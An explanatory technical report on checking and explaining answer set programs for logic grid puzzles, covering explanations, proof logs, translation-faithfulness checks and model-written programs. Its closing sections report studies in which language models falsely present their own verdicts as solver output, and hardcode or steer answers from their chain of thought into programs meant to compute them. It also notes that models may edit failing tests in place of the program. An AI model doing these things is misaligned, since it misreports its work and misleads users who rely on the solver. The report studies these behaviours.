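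xASP2 does cite constraints when a fact is missing. In a problem about stacking blocks, it explains that the agent cannot put a block down at the start because the agent isn't holding it and a constraint forbids impossible actions. For "Against the Grain", it could cite clue 1 to explain why Bonita's item doesn't cost $275. For a fact that is present, however, xASP2 accepts only rules that have the fact in their head, and a constraint has no fact in its head.

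UCOREXPLAIN lacks this restriction. It tries to show that leaving the fact out would lead to a contradiction, which can involve constraints. Eiter and colleagues describe a simple version that forbids only that fact and keeps the rest of the answer set fixed. This is not much use for a puzzle. With the other `match` facts fixed, Yvette has no item, but the choice rule requires her to have one, so the explanation would be that she made the $275 sandalwood item because she made none of the other eight.

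In *Answer Set Explanations via Preferred Unit-Provable Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Alviano, 2024), UCOREXPLAIN ranks explanations that rely on the program's rules above those that assume parts of the answer set. It accepts only contradictions that it can reach through simple inferences, so that people can follow them. These inferences cannot prove everything that follows from the rules, so when a proof requires comparing several cases, the system may still have to assume more of the answer set.

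### Why does Yvette's item cost $275?

In a puzzle with one solution, a chosen fact has a better explanation than the choice, because every alternative breaks a rule. To find this explanation, we ask why the fact holds in every answer set and take nothing from the answer set for granted. We start by supposing the opposite, that Yvette's item does not cost $275:

```
:- match("Yvette",275,W).
```

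With this constraint, the program that Ishay and colleagues supply for "Against the Grain" has no answer set. We can then look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Sarkar used such subsets to find mistakes in faulty programs, but this program is correct, so the subset shows which rules the conclusion depends on. We keep the opening facts, the choice rule and the new constraint fixed, so only the rule against repeats and the four clues can be removed.

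Removing clue 1 makes no difference, and there is still no answer set. Removing any other clue lets Yvette's item cost $225:

| Clue removed | Arrangement that fits the other three clues |
|---|---|
| Clue 2 | Yvette $225 poplar, Tabitha $275 ash, Bonita $325 sandalwood |
| Clue 3 | Yvette $225 sandalwood, Tabitha $275 ash, Bonita $325 poplar |
| Clue 4 | Yvette $225 ash, Tabitha $275 poplar, Bonita $325 sandalwood |

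A set of rules that lacks any one of clues 2, 3 and 4 therefore can't produce a contradiction. The rule against repeats is necessary too. Without it, all three employees could have made ash items, Bonita's for $325 and the others' for $225, and no clue would be violated. So the only minimal set consists of the rule against repeats and clues 2, 3 and 4.

A conclusion can also have several minimal sets. For example, we can conclude that Yvette's item doesn't cost $325 from the rule against repeats together with either clue 1 or clue 2. Under clue 1, Bonita's item costs $325, and under clue 2, the poplar item costs more than Yvette's. An explanation that cites only one of these clues is correct, but it doesn't show that the other would have been enough.

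The table also shows why Yvette's item costs $275 rather than $225. Eiter and colleagues call this a contrastive explanation. Their method searches for a program that would produce the $225 result while keeping as many of the original rules as possible. Here, dropping any one of clues 2, 3 and 4 is enough.

The minimal set identifies the relevant rules, but a reader still has to work out how they combine. The argument takes five steps:

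| Step | Already known | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Clue 2 | The poplar item does not cost $225. |
| 2 | – | Clue 3 | The sandalwood item does not cost $225. |
| 3 | Steps 1 and 2 | No repeats | The ash item costs $225. |
| 4 | Step 3 | No repeats | The $275 item is not ash. |
| 5 | Step 4 | Clue 4 | The $275 item is Yvette's. |

The poplar item costs more than Yvette's and the sandalwood item costs more than Tabitha's, so neither can have the lowest price, $225. The $225 item must therefore be ash. The $275 item is either ash or Yvette's, and since ash costs $225, it is Yvette's.

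This argument differs from the search by hand at the beginning, which used clue 1 straight away and settled Tabitha's price before Yvette's. Both lead to the right answer, but only the minimal set shows that Yvette's price doesn't depend on Bonita's.

### Explaining a whole puzzle step by step

Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, automated this type of explanation for entire grid puzzles. Their system, ZebraTutor, starts with an empty grid and fills in every cell, including those that rule out a match, such as "the poplar item does not cost $225". Each step combines facts already in the grid with one or more rules to derive new facts.

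To find a step, the system takes a fact that must be true, assumes its opposite, and computes a minimal unsatisfiable subset of the known facts and the rules. Every member of the subset is necessary for the step, so the explanation contains nothing redundant. But it may not be the smallest explanation, because another minimal subset may have fewer members.

Many steps are usually available at any point, and the system picks the one with the lowest cost. For a step that uses a set of known facts E and a set of rules S, the cost is

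b(S) + |E| + 5 × |S|

where |E| and |S| are the numbers of facts and rules. The term b(S) is 0 if the step needs only one of the rules common to all grid puzzles, such as the rule against repeats. It is 100 if the step combines several of these common rules without a clue, and otherwise 100 for each clue. If we count the rule against repeats as a single rule, step 3 in the table above costs 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 and step 5 costs 100 + 1 + 5 = 106. The system therefore fills in everything that follows easily from the grid before it turns to another clue, as many people do.

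Bogaerts and colleagues tested the system on nine puzzles from a book, each with four categories of five items. A full explanation took between 110 and 122 steps. More than 80% of the steps used no clue and only completed rows or columns or combined two known matches. No step needed two clues at once. They also explained a harder puzzle about pasta dishes, sent to them by someone who had got stuck and wondered whether it was correct.

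Some steps remained hard to follow although they could not be made smaller. In the pasta puzzle, one clue is that the person who ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon. From this and three known facts, the system concluded in a single step that the farfalle did not cost $8. For such steps, it adds a nested explanation, a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the farfalle cost $8. Damon didn't eat farfalle, so Damon didn't pay $8.
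2. The farfalle then didn't cost $16. Neither did two of the other dishes, so the rotini did.
3. But if the rotini cost $16, the clue requires Damon to have paid $8, which is a contradiction.

The system found a nested explanation for every step that combined a clue with other rules. Explaining a whole puzzle took between 15 minutes and a few hours, because Bogaerts and colleagues had not tried to make the code fast.

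They used a different solver, but their method works for any language in which rules have well-defined solutions, including ASP. The program for "Against the Grain" would need a small addition. It has no single fact for "the poplar item costs $225", because a `match` fact always includes the employee. A helper rule can supply such facts:

```
costs(W,P) :- match(E,P,W).
```

The cost function reflects what the researchers noticed while working on puzzles, and smaller steps are not always clearer. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) show two explanations for the same Sudoku cell. One uses four known numbers and three rules. The other uses eight known numbers but only one rule, and they consider it easier to understand although it is larger. Instead of setting the costs by hand, they let a user choose between pairs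 of explanations and adjust the weight of each feature after every choice. Their method of selecting the pairs led to better explanations than the standard method, with simulated users on Sudokus and grid puzzles and with real people on Sudokus.

Leaving details out of long explanations may also help. Eiter and colleagues cite 2026 work by Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, which found that grouping details improved understanding and omitting irrelevant ones reduced mental effort.

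### Explanations in a language model's words

A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a list of rules, so it is of little help to someone who doesn't know ASP. Eiter and colleagues report on preliminary work from 2024 by Geibinger, Oetsch and Kaminski, in which a language model turns the user's question into a formal one, conventional software finds the minimal unsatisfiable subset, and the model puts the result into ordinary language.

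This makes the explanation easier to read but adds two translations, and either can be wrong. If the model misunderstands the question, the user gets a correct explanation of something else. For example, the model might turn the question about Yvette's price into one about her whole item, including the wood, and the explanation would then cover more than the user asked about.

A model that puts the result into words can also use clues outside the subset. If asked to explain Yvette's price, it might write that Bonita has already taken the $325 price. This is true and sounds relevant, but it relies on clue 1, which is not in the subset.

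A mistranslated clue is a more serious case. Suppose the rule for clue 3 again has the wrong sign ($50 more instead of $50 less), but the comment above it states the clue correctly. A model given both could base its explanation on the comment. The user would then read that Tabitha's item costs $50 less, as in the puzzle, and the explanation would hide the mistake in the rule.

Messages like those in xclingo can be wrong in the same way, especially if a language model wrote them along with the rules. But each message has a fixed wording, so a person only has to check it against its rule once. A model can word every explanation differently, so a reader would have to check each one.

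Software can check part of such an explanation if the cited rules remain visible. We can give clingo only those rules, the known facts and the negation of the conclusion. If there is no answer set, the conclusion follows from what the explanation cites. The same test would work for steps that a language model proposed by itself. Eiter and colleagues leave open whether models can find good explanations in this way. The test doesn't cover the prose, so someone still has to compare the sentences with the rules.

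### Proofs that there is no other solution

Besides an explanation of the result, a person may want assurance that the solver made no mistake. A simple program can provide this for an answer set by checking it against the rules. But when clingo reports that there is no answer set, or no further one, it prints nothing that anyone could check.

Uniqueness is a claim of this kind. To test it for "Against the Grain", we can forbid the known solution:

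```
:- match("Tabitha",225,"ash"),
   match("Yvette",275,"sandalwood"),
   match("Bonita",325,"poplar").
```

If the extended program has no answer set, there is no other solution. A person could confirm this result by checking all 36 possible arrangements of this puzzle, but nobody could do that for a 12 × 12 grid.

A proof log closes this gap. While the solver searches, it writes down a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction, and a second program, the checker, verifies each of them. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to search for anything. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates the principle with four statements:

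1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof adds two lines. Line 5 is "x" and refers to statements 1 and 2. The checker tests it by setting x to false. Then y must be true by statement 1, and statement 2 fails. Line 6 is the contradiction and refers to line 5 and statements 3 and 4. Since x is true, y must be true by statement 3, and statement 4 fails. Each line lists the statements it needs in the order they are used, so the checker only has to apply them in that order.

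A proof for ASP also needs a type of step that excludes groups of facts that support only one another, because an answer set cannot contain such groups. They don't arise in the program for a grid puzzle. *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (2019) introduced a proof format, ASP-DRUPE, that includes this type of step. A proof in this format exists exactly when a program has no answer set, and the time to check it grows at most polynomially with its length.

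Until recently, no widely used ASP solver wrote such proofs with its normal settings. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, add this ability to clingo and write two separate checkers. The agents also proved mathematically that the checkers accept only correct results, and established proof software verified these mathematical proofs. Both checkers accepted clingo's proof in all but 31 of 15,693 test runs, and those 31 runs had produced no valid proof. Writing the proofs increased solving time by about 16%.

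The project also showed that the concern about solvers is justified, because clasp found no answer set for a program that had two. The error affected only an unusual form of ground program that gringo, clingo's grounder, doesn't produce, so a puzzle written in clingo's ordinary language would not have triggered it. Clasp's maintainers fixed the error within days of Philipp's report in November 2026.

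Proof logs are not meant for people to read. They refer to ground rules by number, and some of the proofs that Philipp checked for other types of solver took up several gigabytes. The five steps are a better explanation of why Yvette's item costs $275.

The proofs also start from the ground program, so they don't check the grounding itself. If gringo omitted one of the six constraints it makes from clue 1, clasp could solve the resulting program correctly and produce a valid proof, but for the wrong rules. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call this a trust gap and note that clingo provides no certificate for its grounding. They built a grounder that logs each step for a separate checker, but it works for a restricted form of first-order logic and not yet for ASP.

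## How can someone check that the program says what the puzzle says?

A solver guarantees that its answer follows from the program, but not that the program translates the puzzle faithfully, because the puzzle's text is not part of its input. A proof log can't check the translation either, since it only confirms that the solver worked correctly on the rules it was given.

The same gap exists wherever people use formal proof. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that is supposed to sort a list. If its formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test collection includes 182 short programs whose English descriptions don't match their formal specifications, and a verifier accepts all of them.

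The checks in this section run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. Two faulty versions of the program for "Against the Grain" show what each check can find:

- In the reversed program, the rule for clue 3 has the wrong sign, so that Tabitha's item costs $50 more than the sandalwood one instead of $50 less.
- The incomplete program has no rule for clue 1, that Bonita's item costs $325.

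### Running the program and counting the answer sets

Running a program takes seconds and reveals syntax errors, contradictions and, if clingo computes all the answer sets, missing or weak rules. Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, had Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B write programs for questions about the positions of objects. They sorted the failures by what clingo returned, with the most common first:

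1. nothing, for example because of a typo or because the model had written prose
2. one answer set without an answer to the question
3. one answer set with several answers
4. one answer set with a single, wrong answer
5. several answer sets

Every question had exactly one answer, so even someone who doesn't know the solution can recognize a fault from any of these symptoms except the fourth, which looks like success. Its most common cause was a mistranslated sentence, such as "above N and to the right" turned into a fact that meant only "above". Kaur and colleagues give no counts, but the fourth symptom probably accounts for a larger share of the failures in stronger models, which make fewer syntax errors.

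Both faulty versions of "Against the Grain" pass this check. The reversed program even has the same number of answer sets as the correct one after each clue. We can see why from the six arrangements that remain after clues 1 and 2, since Bonita's item costs $325 in all of them.

| Tabitha | Yvette | Sandalwood | Poplar | Ash | Which rule for clue 3 keeps it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $275 | $225 | $325 | $275 | $225 | correct |
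| $275 | $225 | $225 | $275 | $325 | reversed |
| $275 | $225 | $275 | $325 | $225 | neither |
| $275 | $225 | $225 | $325 | $275 | reversed |
| $225 | $275 | $275 | $325 | $225 | correct |
| $225 | $275 | $225 | $325 | $275 | neither |

Each rule keeps two arrangements, and clue 4 removes one from each pair. This leaves the correct program with the fifth row and the reversed program with the fourth.

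The incomplete program also has one answer set, and it is the right one, because clues 2, 3 and 4 are enough to determine the whole arrangement.

Comparing the answer with the clues takes another minute and reveals the error in the reversed program, since Tabitha's item costs more than the sandalwood one in its answer. If an arrangement fits every clue and the puzzle has only one solution, the arrangement is right even if the program has errors, so someone who only wants the solution doesn't need to check the program.

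But a program can give the right answer without being faithful to the puzzle, as the incomplete program shows. Faithfulness matters when people use the program for more than the answer, such as explaining it or proving that no other solution exists. It also matters when the result is "yes", "no" or "no solution", because the reader then has no arrangement to compare with the text.

### Reading each rule beside its clue

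In the style of the 2023 pipeline, with the clue as a comment above it, the faulty rule looks like this:

```
% clue 3: Tabitha's item costs $50 less than
%         the sandalwood one.
P=Q+50 :- match(E,P,W), match(F,Q,V),
            E="Tabitha", V="sandalwood".
```

To find the mistake, a reader has to work out that P is Tabitha's price and Q is the sandalwood item's price, then notice that the equation makes P larger. It helps to try a value, such as $225 for the sandalwood item, which makes Tabitha's price $275 under the rule. It may also help to cover the comment while putting the rule into words, because a reader who has just seen "less" expects to find it in the rule.

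A missing rule is easier to find, as long as the reader goes through the puzzle's clues and looks for each one's rule in the program. Someone who reads only the incomplete program will find nothing wrong with its rules.

Some notation can mislead a careful reader. Kaur and colleagues found this translation of a sentence that placed F to the right of X and below it:

```
right("F","X"), down("F","X").
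```

A comma means "and" in a rule's body, but here it is in the head, where it means "or". The program therefore has two answer sets instead of one containing both facts. Amendola, Berei and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited* that ASP programs can easily seem correct but be wrong, often because people interpret the rules by intuition.

Ishay and colleagues called most of their pipeline's errors easy to correct, but this was their own judgement as ASP specialists, and they didn't test it on other readers. Amster and colleagues mention a case from another field, the vericoding benchmark, which is a collection of formal specifications for programs. Its creators read the specifications by hand and judged about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated. Expert reading can therefore find faults that a verifier misses, but these figures don't show how many faults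 the readers overlooked or how well someone with little training would do.

A language model can also compare the program with the puzzle, but it can make the same kind of mistake it is supposed to find. When Ren and colleagues asked o3-mini to check a proposed answer set, it misquoted one of the rules. The rule's head meant that something was not a winter sport, but the model dropped the negation and reached the wrong verdict.

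Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how often models miss such changes. They took correct translations of English sentences into first-order logic and altered each in one place, for example by removing a negation or swapping two names. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, rejected 97.8% of the altered formulas when the sentences came from ProofWriter, a benchmark of mostly short, simple sentences. It rejected only 49.9% when each sentence involved seven to ten different properties or relations. A majority vote of Qwen2.5-7B and two other small models rejected fewer, 61.1% and 26.8% respectively. The clues of a grid puzzle are usually short, so it is sensible to have a model read them one at a time.

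### Removing clues one at a time

We can also check what each rule in the program contributes. We remove the rule for one clue, compute all the answer sets, then put the rule back and repeat with the next one.

| Clue removed | Answer sets of the correct program | Answer sets of the reversed program |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| clue 1 | 1 | 2 |
| clue 2 | 3 | 1 |
| clue 3 | 2 | 2 |
| clue 4 | 2 | 2 |

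The numbers alone don't show which program is faulty, because each program has one rule that can be removed without changing anything. This is the rule for clue 1 in the correct program and the rule for clue 2 in the reversed one. Such a rule either encodes a clue that the other clues already imply or has no effect.

To tell these two possibilities apart, one can run each clue's rule with only the choice rule and the rule against repeats. A rule with no effect would leave all 36 arrangements. In the correct program, the rules for clues 1 and 2 each leave 12, the rule for clue 3 leaves 8, and the rule for clue 4 leaves 16.

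The arrangements that come back when a rule is gone are more informative than their number. Each of them should violate the clue whose rule we removed, since that rule was the only thing excluding it. In the correct program, removing clue 2 brings back two arrangements:

- Bonita $325 ash, Yvette $275 sandalwood, Tabitha $225 poplar
- Bonita $325 sandalwood, Tabitha $275 ash, Yvette $225 poplar

The poplar item is cheaper than Yvette's in the first and is Yvette's own in the second, so both violate clue 2, as they should.

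In the reversed program, removing the rule for clue 3 brings back one arrangement, in which Tabitha's item costs $225 and the sandalwood one costs $275. This arrangement fits the text of clue 3, so the rule should not have excluded it. It is also the puzzle's true solution. A person can find the mistake this way by comparing one arrangement with one English sentence, without understanding the rule.

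Removing a clue from a large puzzle may allow too many arrangements to list. The checker then only needs to forbid the original answer and have clingo find one other arrangement. However, someone who looks at a single arrangement can miss a mistake that shows up only in some of the others.

The method also misses mistakes that the other clues hide. If the rule for clue 4 mistakenly requires at least one of its two statements to be true, instead of exactly one, the program gives the same arrangement with or without the rule.

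### Testing rules on small cases

We can test a rule directly by giving it a few facts for which we already know the right result. Two tests are enough to expose the mistake in the reversed program. In each, clingo runs only the rule for clue 3 and the facts in the first column.

| Facts | Expected result | Correct rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabitha $225 ash, Yvette $275 sandalwood | allowed | 1 answer set | no answer set |
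| Tabitha $275 ash, Yvette $225 sandalwood | forbidden | no answer set | 1 answer set |

A rule needs at least one test of each kind, because a rule that does nothing would pass the first test and a rule that forbids everything would pass the second. Someone who knows no ASP can also approve the first two columns.

*LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, write tests along with its ASP code. It used FOLIO, a benchmark in which the model must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given several statements. Each test adds facts to the program and specifies either that the result should be a contradiction or that certain facts should appear in every answer set, in at least one, or in none. For the statement that no baked sweets are spicy, a test might add a baked sweet b and require the program to conclude that b is not spicy.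 The model must also name the rules each test covers. If a test fails, the model receives an explanation and can revise the program up to four times.

Kalyanpur and colleagues also gave the model guidelines on what to test for each type of statement and measured the effect of leaving them out. The rows of the table differ in the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Worked examples | No tests | Tests without guidelines | Tests with guidelines |
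|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.6% | 78.7% | 81.2% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 80.2% | 85.8% |

The tests improved both versions when used with guidelines, but without guidelines they made the version with 20 examples worse. There were only about 200 problems, so the gain from 83.3% to 85.8% is about five problems.

Passing more tests didn't always mean giving more right answers. In the version with eight examples, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 81% after the second revision to 86% after the fourth, but accuracy did not change. This may be because the instructions let the model change a failed test instead of the program.

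Kalyanpur and colleagues warn that tests may not capture the intended meaning, and that a program can pass them for the wrong reasons. A model that misreads "less" as "more" is likely to make the same mistake in both the rule and its test. Tests written by a person, or by a second model given the clue but not the rule, would be safer.

Tools for testing ASP programs are older than this use of language models, and the first language for writing such tests appeared in 2011. Amendola and colleagues built a newer one, in which tests are written inside the program as special comments, which the solver ignores. In one of their examples, the program colours three points, all connected to one another, with three colours so that no two connected points match. The test requires the first point to be red in exactly two answer sets.

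To find out how well small tests catch mistakes, Amendola and colleagues took correct programs for three well-known problems and used software to make nine faulty versions of each, for instance by deleting a rule or swapping two terms. Each of the 27 faulty versions failed at least one test. Running all the tests on all the versions took 5,700 runs and 135 seconds. This supports the small-scope hypothesis, which says that most mistakes show up on small inputs. But Amendola and colleagues knew the correct programs when they wrote the tests. The clues in a logic grid puzzle are new each time, so someone has to write new tests for each clue.

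We can test the program against a trusted solution, such as one from a puzzle book's answer page. If the solution isn't among the program's answer sets, we can check it against each rule to see which one excludes it. In the reversed program, the true solution violates only the rule for clue 3. ASP debuggers are available for programs too large to search by hand. Ishay and Lee name two, SPOCK and OUROBOROS, that could help a model find the fault in a program with no answer set.

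### Translating the program back into English

A person can have a model translate the rules back into English, then compare the result with the clues instead of reading the rules. Some systems automate the comparison too. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a text into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. An SMT solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

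The reversed rule could easily survive this procedure:

1. The model mistranslates clue 3 as `P=Q+50`.
2. It correctly puts this rule into English: Tabitha's item costs $50 more than the sandalwood one.
3. It correctly translates this sentence into `P=Q+50`.

The two rules agree because the mistake happened before the first one was written. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that both versions can share the same wrong meaning, but they still found the check informative on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. A separate language model measured how much the English differed in meaning from the original, and the difference was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the round trip as for those that passed. A sentence that a model translates differently each time is probably difficult.

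However, the round trip is a weak test for a specific mistake. When Clark and Katz applied one to their altered formulas, it rejected only 22% of those from ProofWriter and 16% of those from PrOntoQA, a similar benchmark.

Comparing the new English sentence with the original one works better. In the method of Amster and colleagues, one model describes the formal text in English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the description and the requirement mean the same thing. They tested it on 3,234 pairs, each matching a requirement with a formal statement in one of four specification and proof languages, not including ASP. Their score is the average of the percentage of matching pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected.

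| Method | Score, by language |
|---|---|
| One model compares the requirement with the formal text | 79.6–84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless differences and typical mistakes | 83.0–88.9% |
| One model describes the formal text, another compares | 87.9–93.1% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For statements in Lean, one of the four languages, the two-step method rejected only 88.4% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list. When the judge also saw the formal text, the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gained almost nothing over a single comparison with the list.

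The model that describes the text must not be shown what the text is supposed to mean. When Amster and colleagues showed the model the requirement, the share of mismatches the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. For programs like the one for "Against the Grain", this means deleting the comments first so that the model can't simply repeat them.

### Comparing independently written programs

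The check that takes the most work is to have another person or model translate the puzzle without seeing the first program. If the two programs have different answer sets, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous. If they have the same answer sets, their rules can still differ, as with the incomplete program and the correct one, which have the same single answer set.

It is therefore better to compare the programs clue by clue, and clingo can do this. Suppose that the first program contains the reversed rule for clue 3 and the second contains the correct one. We run the first program's choice rule, its rule against repeats and its rule for clue 3, and add these lines:

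```
broken :- match("Tabitha",P,W),
          match(E,Q,"sandalwood"), P!=Q-50.
:- not broken.
```

The first of these rules derives the fact `broken` if an arrangement violates the second program's version of the clue, and the constraint keeps only such arrangements. Every answer set is then an arrangement that the first program's rule accepts and the second's rejects. There are eight here, and a person can decide which rule is right by looking at any one of them. To show that two rules agree, we have to run the comparison in both directions and find no answer set in either.

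This comparison covers only the arrangements of one puzzle. Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Anthem 2.0*, describe a tool, anthem, that can prove two programs equivalent for every permitted input. It distinguishes two relations. Programs are strongly equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes the answer sets. This is the case for these two rules:

```
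q(X+1) :- p(X).
q(X) :- p(X-1).
```

Two programs are externally equivalent if they produce the same output from the same input, even if they use different helper facts. Anthem can also compare a program with a specification in first-order logic.

Anthem doesn't accept rules that count the elements of a set, so the choice rule for "Against the Grain" and several others would need rewriting. If Anthem finds no proof, the programs may still be equivalent. For a single puzzle, the comparison in clingo is simpler and gives a definite answer. Anthem is a better fit for rules that many puzzles share, such as those of Sudoku.

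Agreement between two translations is good evidence that they are correct only if they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate the same programming task into logic 30 times. Only five translations were correct. The largest group of equivalent translations had eight members, all wrong in the same way, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong translation.

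One method constructs two small formal languages for each task, designed so that the same meaning must be structured differently in each. The model translates the task into both, and the method accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on another, compared with the best of three other methods, including voting and round trips.

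Writing the second program in a different existing language may not be enough to catch a misread clue. Clue 3 becomes `P=Q-50` in ASP and can be `tabitha == sandalwood - 50` in Z3. These are so similar that a model that misreads the clue could easily put the wrong sign in both. The model might be less likely to repeat the mistake if the second program listed the permitted price pairs instead ($225 for Tabitha with $275 for sandalwood, or $275 for Tabitha with $325 for sandalwood).

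Clark and Katz avoid shared mistakes by not using a language model for the second translation. They use a handwritten grammar of English to derive the possible logical meanings of a sentence, and Z3 checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. This method rejected every altered formula in their tests, but it was inconclusive for 22% of the correct translations from ProofWriter. When every sentence in a problem had to pass the check, the method answered only about a quarter of that benchmark's questions, though all of those correctly. Its logic also has no arithmetic, so it couldn't express clue 3.

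Two translations can also disagree when neither contains a mistake. Clark and Katz cite an examination of existing collections that found more than one legitimate meaning in up to 48% of the sentences. In "Against the Grain", clue 4 states that the $275 item is either the ash one or Yvette's. The clue by itself allows 16 of the 36 arrangements if "either ... or" excludes both, and 20 if it doesn't. Comparing rules for the two readings would find the four arrangements in which Yvette made a $275 ash item, but only the puzzle's author could say whether the clue was meant to exclude them.

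## Does the program show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose a program for "Against the Grain" has passed all these checks. Its rules match the clues, and clingo has computed its only answer set. A reader can then use the program to explain the answer. For example, Yvette's item costs $275 because of clues 2, 3 and 4 and the rule against repeats.

The program doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. The model may have solved the whole puzzle in its chain of thought before it wrote the first rule. The program could still be identical to one written by a model that only translated the clues and left the search to the solver, and Clingo would print the same answer. Running the program is enough to test whether the answer follows from the rules, but determining how the model worked requires other evidence.

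Even the claim about the program assumes that the answer came from the solver. In the pipelines described so far, ordinary code runs clingo and collects its output. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, instead had models report the solver's result. They gave five models formal versions of sentences from confidentiality agreements and asked for the verdict that Z3 would reach on whether one sentence followed from another. Then they ran Z3 themselves. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the model reported a definite verdict as if it came from the solver when Z3 had found none. The highest figure falls to 28.6% when cases with an invalid formal version are excluded. The models' verdicts matched the human labels more often than Z3's did, so checking accuracy against those labels would not have exposed the false reports.

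### Solving the problem before writing the program

When Amonkar and colleagues compared programs with direct solving, they noticed that models did much of the solver's work in their chains of thought and sometimes copied the result into the program. To measure how common this is, the same group collected 2,000 chains of thought, each with the program that followed it, in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, whose full reasoning is visible. The study could not include leading proprietary models because they return at most a summary of their reasoning.

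Three of the four problem types were also in the earlier comparison: ZebraLogic puzzles, scheduling a meeting and meeting friends around a city. The fourth was rearranging stacks of blocks. The models wrote either a Python program that did its own search or code for a solver. The solver was a planning program for the blocks and Z3 for the other problems. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to let the program solve the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

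The study defines solver-like behaviour as text in the chain of thought that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. In the puzzle "Against the Grain", an example would be "the ash item must cost $225". The definition excludes statements such as "I need a rule that compares two prices", as well as restating a clue or deciding what an ambiguous clue means. If the chain of thought gives a value to every unknown, it contains a complete answer.

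Each program then gets one of four labels, depending on what it does with that answer. The study didn't use ASP, so the examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Label | What the program does | What this could look like in ASP |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | prints the answer without computing it | three `match` facts and no rules for the clues |
| Partly fixed | computes the answer, but with some decisions from the chain of thought written in | an added rule that the ash item costs $225 |
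| Steered | searches, but with a preference chosen to bring back the same answer | a preference for the arrangement already found |
| Independent | computes the answer from the problem alone | the original program |

Steering makes sense only for problems with several solutions, which a logic grid puzzle shouldn't have. Programs with any of the first three labels reuse something from the chain of thought.

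Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, assigned these labels because the texts were too long for people to read in full. Its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs. A human who saw the model's evidence agreed with 38 of 40 labels on the programs. This is a weaker test because the evidence could have swayed the human.

Solver-like behaviour occurred in 85% of the chains of thought and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77%, the model reached a complete answer before writing the program. In one example, GPT-OSS had to find a half-hour meeting slot for Emily, Melissa and Frank. It worked out that only 9:00 to 9:30 was possible, wrote "Thus answer", and then wrote a program that searched the whole working day for a free slot. The program does not show that the model had already found the answer.

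The ZebraLogic puzzles with Z3 are the closest match to this report's subject, because they are grid puzzles and a solver does the search. Each model was given 100 of them.

| Model | Some solving in the text | Complete answer in the text | Correct, of the answers checked | Programs that inherited something | Programs with no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 98 | 97 of 97 | 0 | 6 |
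| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 | 47 | 45 of 47 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 100 | 91 of 95 | 2 | 38 |

DeepSeek and Qwen had solved nearly all the puzzles before they started writing the programs. Qwen's programs were less reliable than the answers it had already reached. Only 59 of its 100 programs gave the right answer, mainly because many called Z3 functions that don't exist.

This work was mostly redundant, but it may help a model write code that runs. Amonkar and colleagues compared different attempts at the same problem and found no link between the amount of solver-like text and accuracy. But 25% of programs crashed when the chain of thought contained no solving, compared with 12% when it contained some.

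### Programs that inherit the answer

Of the 1,791 programs that ran and printed something, most computed the answer afresh, but 163 (9%) were given some or all of it in advance: 47 were hardcoded, 88 partly fixed and 28 steered. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the hardcoded programs, all in Python for the problems about meeting friends. One of them was counted as correct because its itinerary was correct, although the program only prints four prewritten sentences, from "You start at Nob Hill at 9:00AM" to a meeting with Robert at 11:15.

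Hardcoded and independent programs differ in accuracy most clearly when the chain of thought contains a wrong answer. In these cases, none of the 19 hardcoded programs and only 1 of the 13 partly fixed ones gave the right answer, compared with 32% of the 84 independent programs. When the answer in the chain of thought was right, at least 93% of the programs with each label were right too, so someone who checks only the output can't tell a hardcoded program from one that searches.

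However, computing the answer again is not a fully independent check. Of those 84 independent programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. The labels may have missed some subtle copying, but a simpler explanation is that the model misread the problem once and used that misreading in both its text and its program.

In ASP, the harm would depend on what else is in the program. Suppose that a model solves "Against the Grain" in its chain of thought and writes down the result:

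```
match("Tabitha",225,"ash").
match("Yvette",275,"sandalwood").
match("Bonita",325,"poplar").
```

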